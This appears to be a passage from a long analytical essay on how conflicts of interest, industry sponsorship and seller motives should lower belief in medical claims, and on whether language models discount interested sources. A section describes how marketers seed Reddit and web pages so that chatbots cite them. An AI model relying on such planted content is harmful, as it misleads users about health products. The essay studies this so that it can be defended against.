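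Comparisons with payment records show that many conflict-of-interest declarations are incomplete. *Accuracy of Conflict of Interest Disclosure Among Australian Clinical Trial Authors* (Flood, Mintzes and colleagues) checked 120 drug trials from 2020 against Australian industry payment data. In 47% of the trials, at least one Australian author had an undisclosed conflict. The researchers found undisclosed conflicts for 24% of the 323 Australian authors, or 38% after excluding the 116 non-clinicians, whom they couldn't check. About half of the omissions were false statements that the author had no conflicts. The median undisclosed amount was 8,944 Australian dollars. Authors omitted about as much in journals with strict disclosure instructions as in journals with weaker ones.

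American results are similar. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* reports that at two surgical meetings, 82 of the 165 speakers and co-authors with significant payments had declared nothing. *Behind the Paywall* finds that authors in two leading psychiatry journals had not disclosed 14.2% of the $4.54 million they received. However, only 27 authors met the study's criteria, and the ten highest earners at each journal accounted for most of the undisclosed money.

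Finding no payment is much weaker evidence than finding one. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* explains that industry associations run most countries' databases and that many let doctors opt out. In Britain, only about 55% of payments appear under an individual's name. Research money may also reach a doctor through a hospital or another organisation (Su, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*), so a search for direct payments could miss it.

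The best estimate of how much public records miss comes from outside medicine. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources for links between social media researchers and technology companies. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a link. It also compared those sources with journal editors' CVs and found that the public record contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Public records probably capture more of doctors' industry funding, because medicine has payment registers and social media research doesn't, but an empty search result still doesn't show that a doctor is independent.

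Ties to drug companies also vary greatly by speciality. Doherty, Lines and colleagues (2026) report in *The Elephant in the Operating Room* that 52.8% of specialists in Australia's dermatologists' college had received at least one recorded drug company payment over nine years, compared with 1.3% in the emergency physicians' college. A model that counted any payment as a serious conflict would distrust more than half of Australia's dermatologists, including those who had received only one small fee for an unrelated product.

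These registers help very little with supplements. Open Payments covers makers of drugs and medical devices, so a supplement company's fee to a doctor usually won't appear there. The US also has no compulsory register of supplements, though Nutritional Outlook reports that CRN, a trade body for supplement makers, supports creating one at the FDA. Trademark and company registers may show who owns a brand, and domain records show when a site was registered and sometimes who registered it. Of the advertorial domains with available records, 56% were less than two years old. A new domain is a useful hint, but honest new clinics and charities have new domains too.

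Trial registries record what researchers planned to measure and when they wrote the plan down. Vinatier and colleagues could check only whether a paper mentioned a registration, because the paper alone doesn't show whether the trial was registered before it began. To find out, a system has to open the registry entry and compare its date with the date the first patient joined.

### What a seller can fake

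A sign remains useful only if sellers find it hard to change. Companies can remove testimonials and list side effects in one rewrite, and they can just as easily add references, a calm tone and an author's biography. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a lawsuit in which one supplement company accuses a competitor of directing hundreds of videos and advertisements with AI-generated "doctors". A court may not accept the accusation, but a small company can clearly afford to produce a convincing fake expert.

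Purchase links and discount codes bring in money, so removing them costs more than omitting an advertising label. An influencer who drops a discount code may lose the commission. Omitting the label is free, although it can break the law.

A favourable result from an independent trial registered in advance is useful evidence because it costs far more to obtain for a product that doesn't work than for one that does. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a well-run trial of a useless supplement has about a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so its seller would need 40 trials on average to get one favourable result. If the supplement works and each trial is large enough to detect this 80% of the time, the seller needs 1.25 trials on average. At half a million dollars per trial, the expected cost is 20 million dollars for the useless supplement and 625,000 dollars for the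 effective one.

This calculation depends on both registration and independence. Without registration, the seller could measure 40 outcomes in one trial and report only the one that looked good by chance, or hide the trials that failed. It could also choose a weak comparison treatment or a flattering analysis if the trial were not independent. Registration alone is weak evidence, since filling in the form is easy.

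| Sign | Where a system finds it | Cost to the seller of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonials, urgency, missing harms | Page text | Almost none |
| References, biography, neutral tone | Page text | Almost none |
| Purchase links, discount codes | Page text and links | Lost sales or commission |
| Funding statement, advertising label | Page or cited paper | None to omit, but some legal risk |
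| Payments to doctors | Payment registers | High if reporting is compulsory, otherwise low |
| Site ownership | Domain and company registers | Low: a new domain or a front organisation |
| Favourable independent trial, registered in advance | Trial registry and journal | High, and much higher if the product doesn't work |

### Pages written for chatbots to cite

Companies now have a reason to change the signs that are easy to change, because chatbots read them too. Marketers call this work generative engine optimisation, or GEO, by analogy with search engine optimisation. IQVIA's *The new consumer health search landscape from SEO to GEO* (2025) advises health companies to make chatbots "a key focus". IQVIA sells services to those companies, so its advice is not evidence that the method works.

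Supplement sellers are hearing similar advice. In April 2026, a guest on the trade podcast *NutraCast* (NutraIngredients, 2026) recommended coverage in independent publications and comments from experts because AI tools favour them. In May, NutraIngredients interviewed the head of a marketing agency about how a brand can become the "default answer" in AI. Earning honest coverage is legitimate, and a good product may deserve it. But such coverage gives a model the seller's message in someone else's words, without the link or logo that would have revealed its source.

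404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports complaints from moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking, where people discuss experiments on their own bodies. The moderators say that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy have been posting there covertly so that chatbots will pick up the posts.

Planting a claim online can get AI search tools to cite it, but not reliably. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers tried failed. An invented term has no competing pages, so a seller with a newly coined ingredient or syndrome may have a better chance of being cited than one writing about vitamin D.

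Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, analysed 468,037 citations in chatbots' answers to commercial questions. Among pages on the same website, chatbots more often cited those whose title and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. Popular tricks such as adding a block of frequently asked questions did not have this effect. For ChatGPT, which pages its own search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in citation, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. So a seller's best move is to write a page that closely matches a likely question, such as "what are the signs of magnesium deficiency?" for a supplement shop.

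Style may still matter. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) lists rules for pages that answer engines prefer, including attributing claims to authoritative sources and, for the GPT-based engine, keeping a purely informational purpose. Both preferences are reasonable, but a seller can satisfy them without changing its claim. Chen and Koudas found that chatbots name brands from their training data as well as brands they find by searching. If a chatbot will name the brand, the seller no longer needs a purchase link on every page, which makes it easier to remove a sign of commercial motive that is otherwise hard to give up.

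### When disclosure is punished

A model trained to distrust any author who declares a conflict of interest would mostly penalise candour. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* reports that 73 of 296 authors had received significant payments, and that 36 of those 73 had disclosed a conflict. The model would distrust those 36 but not the other 37, although the median payment was about 30,000 dollars in both groups. It would also distrust 11 authors who had declared ties too small to count as significant.

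The same rule could lead a model that reads declarations literally to rate Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence, as the least reliable publisher. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* examined reviews of treatments for six common conditions. In 2019, authors declared personal financial conflicts in 50% of Cochrane reviews and 16% of those in other journals. Reviews from China declared none. Some of these differences may be real, but stricter reporting probably explains part of them.

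Advertorial detectors rely partly on standard disclaimers, so an operator who deletes the disclaimer becomes harder to catch. If search engines or chatbots demoted the pages these detectors flag, companies would have an incentive to conceal their interests.

A better system would distinguish between sources it knows have an interest, sources it has confirmed have none, and sources whose interests are unknown. Whether a source says "The authors declare no conflicts" or includes no statement, the system would treat its interests as unknown until it had checked. An interest that a source denied but a register revealed should count for more than one the source declared, though some mismatches are honest mistakes or disagreements about which payments are relevant. How much any of these findings should lower belief in the claim is a separate question.

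### Checking one supplement page

The imaginary memory supplement page that scored so well on DISCERN could appear under a neurologist's name and photograph on a site that presents itself as a brain health magazine.

A commercial interest is likely because the text uses the supplement's brand name but generic names for the alternatives, and a link at the bottom leads to a shop. However, a magazine might also recommend a product it had no stake in. There are few other signs, since the text is calm, mentions nausea and has no testimonials, and the company could easily remove the link.

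The declarations make the page look more trustworthy. According to her biography, the neurologist has no conflicts of interest, and a "Healthy Memory Institute" is listed as the funder of the trial cited on the page. A tool like InfluenceMapper would probably extract the institute's name correctly, but someone would still have to find out who funds the institute.

The system searches outside the page. The trademark register shows which company owns the brand, and the company register shows that one of its directors also runs the institute. The site's domain is 14 months old, and its owner's name is hidden. Open Payments has no entry for the neurologist, but this means little because a supplement maker wouldn't have to report a fee. The researchers registered the trial two months after the last patient finished, so the registry entry can't show whether they reported the outcome they originally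 planned to measure.

The system has found that the trial's funder is linked to the seller, but the neurologist's interest remains unknown. The supplement may still work, but the page contains no independent evidence that it does. If the company had written at the top that it makes and sells the supplement, the system could have identified the seller from that sentence alone, and it should not have given the page less weight because of the disclosure.

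## How much a commercial interest should lower belief in a claim

Once a system has traced a trial to the company that sells the product, it should discount the result according to how much sponsorship changes what trials report. The best evidence on this comes from drug trials, so it applies only loosely to clinic websites and supplement blogs.

### What sponsorship does to trial results

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable efficacy results and half reached favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored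 studies would be about 64% and 67%. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others.

Cochrane's reviewers compared sponsored studies with others on the usual checks for risk of bias. They found no difference in how the studies randomised patients, whether they concealed the allocation, how many patients dropped out or whether any planned outcomes were missing. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which limits who knows which treatment each patient received. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that these checks can't explain.

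However, company-funded trials may report better results because companies test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for instance, beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, and its chance of being the most effective treatment in the trial rose from about 39% to 67%. Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors, so a raw comparison of sponsored and independent trials reflects both bias and companies' good judgement about which drugs to develop.

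Trials of cholesterol-lowering statins show a similar pattern. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that, among industry-sponsored trials of one statin against another, the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker paid for the trial. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4 to 93. But drug quality can't explain results in which each company's statin beats its rivals', because the statins can't all be better than one another.

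Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) used 264 meta-analyses to compare commercially funded trials with other trials of the same clinical question. It divided the odds ratio in the funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a figure below 1 means that the funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no difference.

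The ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in the studies that looked specifically at trials that the funder had likely influenced. If such a trial reports that a drug cuts the odds of a heart attack by 30%, a comparable trial without that influence would report a cut of about 20% on average (0.70 / 0.88 ≈ 0.80).

More data may soon settle the overall figure. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a database of 4,936 trials and reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of them. By contrast, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01 in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of those trials lacked industry funding, which left few for comparison.

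These findings conflict less than they seem to. Trials in the same meta-analysis usually test similar treatments against similar alternatives, so comparing them removes most of the advantage a company gets from testing its drug against a weak alternative. Cochrane's reviewers also counted how often results were favourable, and a company can honestly increase how often that happens by running larger trials, which detect real effects more reliably. So a system should apply only a small correction to the effect size reported in a well-run sponsored trial. It should apply a much larger discount to a company's claim that its drug beats a rival's.

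The discount should also depend on what the funder did. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state the funder's role in design, analysis and reporting, and who makes the final decisions. In two samples of protocols from 2016, only 61% and 39% included this information. A claim should be discounted less if the company gave a grant but never saw the data than if it designed and analysed the trial itself, but readers often can't tell which happened.

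### How a sound trial can still mislead

A company can run a properly randomised and blinded trial and still choose a weak comparison, such as a low dose of the rival drug. In The Hospitalist, Olivier, a researcher who studied cancer drug trials with two colleagues, described a subtler problem: the two groups can have different rules for adjusting doses or for giving drugs that help patients tolerate treatment. If the group on the new drug then does better, nobody can tell whether the drug is superior or the patients just got more aggressive dosing and more support.

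The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Oostrom describes a trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, that found the herb St John's wort was not effective for major depression. An earlier analysis without industry sponsorship had found the herb better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, a group in which even the herb's supporters didn't expect it to work. Both results may be right. The case also shows that a system has to work out which result the sponsor wanted, since Pfizer stood to gain from a negative one.

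Companies can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials of psychiatric drugs, and found that publication depended much more on a good result when the drug's maker sponsored the trial. Under strong assumptions about how many other trials remain hidden, unpublished trials could explain between half and nine tenths of the sponsorship effect. The effect was smaller among trials registered in advance. The usual checks miss this problem because they only look for outcomes missing from published trials.

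Finally, researchers can describe an ordinary result generously. In the studies Cochrane's reviewers examined, conclusions matched the results less often when industry paid (risk ratio 0.83). *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* looked at analyses that combine many trials to compare several treatments at once, and matched 25 industry-sponsored datasets with 25 others. All of the sponsored ones had favourable conclusions, against 80% of the others, yet the effect sizes that could be compared did not differ importantly. *Industry involvement and transparency in the most cited clinical trials* reports that, among industry-funded trials, the odds of a conclusion favouring the sponsor were about three times as high when industry was the only funder. A system can avoid much of this bias by reading the results and ignoring the stated conclusion.

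Methodologists disagree about whether to discount every sponsored trial automatically. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) argued against making funding a standard item and pointed out that highly skilled, experienced professionals tend to run the industry's trials. His position makes sense if reviewers look for specific problems. Sponsorship is a good reason to check for a weak comparator, missing trials and overly favorable wording, but a reader who has already corrected for these would count the same bias twice by also applying the full discount for sponsorship.

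### The discount in Bayes' terms

Bayes' theorem shows how these biases should affect belief. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Before any trial, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a drug works. An independent trial would come out positive 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the reader's belief should be:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 87%

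A sponsored trial is more likely to come out positive in both cases, say 90% of the time if the drug works and 20% if it doesn't:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

The sponsored trial is weaker evidence, but it still more than doubles the reader's belief. Almost all of the discount comes from the 20% chance of a positive result for a drug that doesn't work.

A bare assertion from the seller leaves belief where it was, as with the joint pain supplement. If there is a 99% chance that the company would say the drug works, whether or not it does, the two likelihoods cancel out and belief stays at 30%.

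| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance if the drug works | Chance if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive independent trial | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Positive sponsored trial | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Seller's assertion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30% |
| Negative independent trial | 0.20 | 0.95 | 8% |
| Negative sponsored trial | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% |

If the reader learns that the company registered the trial in advance and used a fair comparator, they should lower the 20% figure. At 10%, a positive result would raise belief to 79%. With the original figures, a second positive sponsored trial would raise belief to 90%, provided that its errors were independent of the first trial's. It would add much less if the company used the same weak comparator in both trials.

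The size of the discount can't be calculated from Cochrane's 1.27 alone, because very different discounts fit that number. In the invented example, 27.5% of independent trials come out positive. If sponsored trials were just as strict, but companies chose drugs well enough that 40% of them worked, 35% of their trials would be positive. That is 1.27 times the independent rate, and a positive result would justify a 91% belief that the drug works. If instead only 30% of the companies' drugs worked, and their trials came out positive for 85% of the drugs that worked and 13.6% of those that didn't, the ratio would again be 1.27. A positive result would then justify only a 73% belief.

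The same problem affects the raw success rates that people often quote. *Randomised trials in context* cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes, compared with 50% of government-sponsored trials. These figures can't go into the formula as likelihoods, since they don't separate drugs that work from drugs that don't. Comparisons of the same drugs under different funders, like Oostrom's, are more useful, though her result covers only psychiatric drugs and comes mainly from antidepressants.

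### When the seller reports bad news

An admission against interest, a statement that harms the person making it, deserves extra weight. In the last two rows of the table, a negative independent trial lowers belief from 30% to 8%, while a negative sponsored trial lowers it to 5%. The sponsored trial is stronger evidence here because the company had a strong incentive to produce a positive result and still didn't get one. A model that discounted everything from a sponsor equally would wrongly treat a sponsor's negative result as weaker evidence than an independent one.

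An admission deserves extra belief only if it goes against the interests of whoever makes it. A supplement seller who admits that a product can cause "mild nausea" loses very little and may gain trust by looking candid. A company's negative trial of a competitor's product, such as Pfizer's trial of St John's wort, isn't an admission. But if the maker of a memory supplement reports that its own trial found no effect on memory, a reader should take that very seriously.

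### Working backwards from the speaker's motives

The likelihoods above were simply assumed. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive them from what the speaker wants. In their model, a speaker says something, called the utterance *u*, and a listener then chooses an action *a* from a set of possible actions *A*. The action is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

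R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The number λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0, where the speaker cares only about their own reward, to 1, where they care only about the listener's.

Next, the speaker predicts how a trusting listener would react. The term π_L(a | u) is the probability that someone who takes *u* at face value will choose action *a*. The probability that the speaker says *u* is then:

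P_S(u) ∝ exp(β_S × Σ R_joint(a) × π_L(a | u))

The sum Σ runs over all the actions in *A*, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β_S measures how reliably the speaker picks the utterance that best serves their aims.

A vigilant listener knows all this and reasons backwards from what the speaker said:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

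This is Bayes' theorem again, with P_S as the likelihood of the utterance given the rewards, λ and the available actions. The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. The listener averages over the possible values of R_S and λ to get a belief about how good the action is for them.

A simplified example shows what λ does. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to a seller, and the drug is worth 1 to the patient if it works and −1 if it doesn't. The patient buys the drug only if the seller recommends it, and otherwise both get 0. A seller with λ = 0.2 values a sale at 1 if the drug works and at 0.6 if it doesn't (0.2 × −1 + 0.8 × 1). With β_S = 10, this seller recommends the drug more than 99% of the time whether or not it works, so the recommendation carries almost no information. A seller with λ = 0.8 values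 the sale of a useless drug at −0.6 and almost never recommends one. The patient can believe the second seller's recommendation, even though both sellers earn the same amount from a sale.

Oktar and colleagues ran simulations with three possible actions, each worth 0 or 1 to each party. When the listener thought the speaker was purely self-interested, the listener's belief didn't change. As the speaker's reward grew, the listener became more sceptical, because the reward offered another explanation for the recommendation. The researchers compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on, which makes rain less likely. A fully benevolent speaker kept the listener's trust no matter how large the reward was.

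They also tested the predictions on 77 American adults, who imagined someone recommending a credit card. The recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card lower as the bonus rose, and the drop was smaller when they considered the recommender more benevolent, as the model predicts. But the researchers compared only the general pattern and did not fit the model to participants' answers.

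When a stranger stood to gain from a recommendation, participants did more than discount it. Their ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so they took the recommendation as a sign that the card might be worse than others. The simulations didn't allow for this. This inference could be reasonable if bad cards pay bigger bonuses, but participants had no information about that.

The model assumes that the speaker's reward and the listener's are unrelated. In medicine, how well this assumption holds depends on whether patients can tell if a product works. If they keep buying only the drugs that help them, the maker of a good drug has more to gain from advertising than the maker of a bad one, and its claims deserve more credit than the model implies. If patients can't tell, as with a supplement that promises to prevent memory loss in twenty years, the maker profits whether or not the product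 works. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later used the model as a standard for judging language models.

### How doctors discount sponsored trials

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 internists abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour, through features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rates. They also varied the funding disclosure, which listed a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no external funding.

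The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in more rigorous trials. But they were also about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. Blue (2012), in *Physicians much less willing to prescribe drugs tested in pharmaceutical-industry funded trials*, stresses that this held regardless of the quality of the research.

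The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, objected to the doctors' behaviour in an editorial titled "Believe the data". He wrote that decisions should rest on "the quality of the information conveyed in the full study report". *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, defended the doctors, arguing that neither an abstract nor an eight-page article can show every decision that shaped a trial. The company may have chosen a less potent comparator, replaced the main outcome with a more favourable one or withheld other trials, and the published trial would still look rigorous. The post adds that doctors had learned this from drugs such as rofecoxib and rosiglitazone.

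The sceptics have the better argument for anyone who reads only an abstract, while Drazen's advice suits a reader who also has the protocol, the registry entry and the full data. A physician commenting under the post said he believed the journal made a lot of money from industry, partly through reprints. If so, Drazen's employer was an interested party, but this should hardly affect how readers judge his argument, because they can check it for themselves.

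Nobody can say whether willingness should have fallen by half, because the drugs didn't exist and had no true effect for comparison. The doctors also knew that the researchers were studying reactions to funding, so they may have paid more attention to funding than they would at work.

Two other randomised studies found little or no effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, 354 French general practitioners read abstracts of real industry-funded trials, with or without a disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest. Disclosure made no large difference to their confidence in the conclusions, but the researchers had designed the study to detect only a large one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that disclosing industry funding didn't change how Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic, even though they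 expressed critical attitudes to the industry. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible.

So doctors don't apply a consistent discount. A model trained to imitate them could learn to halve its confidence or to ignore the funder, depending on whose judgements it learned from.

### What disclosure does to readers and advisers

Knowing about an interest can improve people's reasoning. Oktar and colleagues cite a study by Gierth and Bromme in which people interpreted a scientist's misleading evidence more accurately after learning that the scientist was associated with lobbying. But disclosure helps only if people know how to use it. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that patients in clinical trials may be unable to judge whether a researcher's conflict is relevant.

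Disclosure can also backfire by changing what the adviser says. In a laboratory experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't correct for it enough. The experiment was very different from a medical consultation, where doctors have professional duties and may see the patient again.

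Something similar may happen in medicine, but there is little evidence for it. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist, had studied how cancer doctors who take industry payments prescribe. He suggested to MDedge that publishing the payments might give doctors a sense of licence, so that they feel less bad about prescribing the company's drug. He was speaking about human psychology in general and had no data on this.

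People can also misuse disclosures to dismiss findings they dislike. The blog Absolutely Maybe warns that the concept of a conflict of interest is "infinitely malleable for those who seek to discredit research results". Almost any researcher has some tie or ambition that an opponent can point to. A chatbot that only adds "the manufacturer funded this trial" to an answer leaves the reader to guess how much the funding matters. The chatbot would be more useful if it explained how the funding could have affected the result, for example by pointing out that the company compared its drug with a low dose of the rival and hasn't published two of its other trials.

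## Whether language models discount interested sources

A chatbot can explain how funding may have shaped a result only if its model accounts for who is speaking and what they gain. Researchers have tested this mostly with invented recommendations, product advertisements and workplace messages, and rarely with medical claims. The results depend heavily on how plainly the text presents the speaker's motive.

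### When the motive is spelled out

Wu and colleagues began their 2025 study with a game for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in pictures. The first player had easy pictures, and the second had hard ones with the same answers. Before giving a final answer, the second player either received a number the first player sent as advice or secretly looked at the first player's real answer. In the second player's role, both models moved their answers further toward the spied answer than toward the advice, as people do. Both also moved further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed for it. So these models already gave less weight to a source that was trying to influence them than to one that wasn't.

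Reasoning in writing before answering made the models more trusting. With it, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number in three of four cases, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

The main experiment extended the credit card study by Oktar and colleagues, which varied the speaker and the payment, to ten language models and to recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. Each language model rated the recommended option, the trustworthiness of each speaker and the attractiveness of each payment. Wu and colleagues fed the trust and payment ratings into the rational model of vigilance and checked how closely its predictions matched the language model's ratings of the option.

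| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures describe systems several generations old.

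As with the DISCERN scores, a high correlation doesn't show that the discounts were the right size. The rational model used each language model's own trust ratings, so rating strangers as far too trustworthy wouldn't lower a language model's correlation.

The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the other large models. They did especially badly when advising a user who had received the recommendation, which is a health chatbot's usual position. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the speaker addressed the model directly and −0.14 when the model was advising a user.

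### Real sponsorship segments

Wu and colleagues then took 300 randomly chosen sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, for products ranging from internet privacy software to nutrition powder. They removed the brand names so that the models couldn't use information about a product from their training data. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations between these ratings and the rational model's predictions ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. At 0.19, the predictions account for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 83% for GPT-4o in the short scenarios.

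The researchers improved results slightly by adding a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose significantly in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question format they tested. In the best case, GPT-4o's correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.31, which still accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Llama improved significantly in just one of its four formats.

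Text length seems to matter too. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one format was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero on the longest quarter. A clinic's treatment page is often longer than an advertising segment and mentions money less directly, so a model may be even less likely to account for the clinic's motive.

These low correlations probably overstate how gullible the models were. In the short scenarios, payments ranged from nothing to a large sum, and speakers ranged from strangers to partners. On YouTube, every speaker was a paid promoter, and the model had to estimate how good the deal was. When motives vary so little, even a properly sceptical model would show a weak correlation, and one that distrusted all 300 advertisements could still score close to zero. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have responded to signs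 of the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out.

### Impossible statistics from a confident source

A chatbot that searches the web usually has to combine several sources, some of which disagree. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) of Amazon tested how six models do this by having each one read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same number, and then give its own estimate. In one public health version, an analyst estimated that 2% of a county had an infection, while the health officer, the state laboratory and the school nurses put it between 8% and 9%.

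The researchers changed only how the analyst supported the estimate. The analyst gave a bare number, a sensible description of the method, or the method with statistics, which in some versions were impossible. For example, an analyst in a business thread reported that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 accounts. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide.

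When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model named the flaw in at least 95% of its reviews. The models missed a subtler error in a marketing thread much more often, and the best model caught it 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so part of their apparent vigilance comes from being asked to find faults.

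In the full thread, this vigilance mostly disappeared. Pradhan and Goley scored each model's reliance on the analyst from 0 (the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources) to 1 (it matched the analyst's). When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across all six models, valid statistics increased the analyst's influence compared with the description of the method alone, and impossible statistics increased it by about 74% as much.

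Some models noticed the problem and relied on the analyst anyway. In one case, Opus 4.5 described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" in its reasoning and then called the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous". For the four models that can run with or without written reasoning, turning it on didn't help them tell valid numbers from impossible ones.

When the analyst described an elaborate method that didn't suit the question, the models gave the estimate little more weight than a number with no explanation. They seem to have judged whether the method sounded appropriate without checking whether the numbers could be true. A supplement company could exploit this by competently describing a trial that it never ran properly, which would probably persuade a model more than a page of pseudoscientific jargon.

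Pradhan and Goley also examined two open models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activity. When the model's input was the claim alone, a probe trained on one topic could usually tell valid from impossible statistics on another. When the input was the whole thread, the same kind of probe did barely better than chance. This suggests that the models mostly fail to apply a general check in the first place, although the reasoning excerpts show that they sometimes identify an error and then disregard it.

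### What instructions to verify achieve

The researchers tried three additional instructions. The first, a general request to think critically, made no meaningful difference. The second was to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of error the researchers had planted, which a real operator couldn't know in advance. The table shows how much the second and third changed each model's reliance on the analyst.

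| Model | Verify: impossible statistics | Verify: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
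| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |

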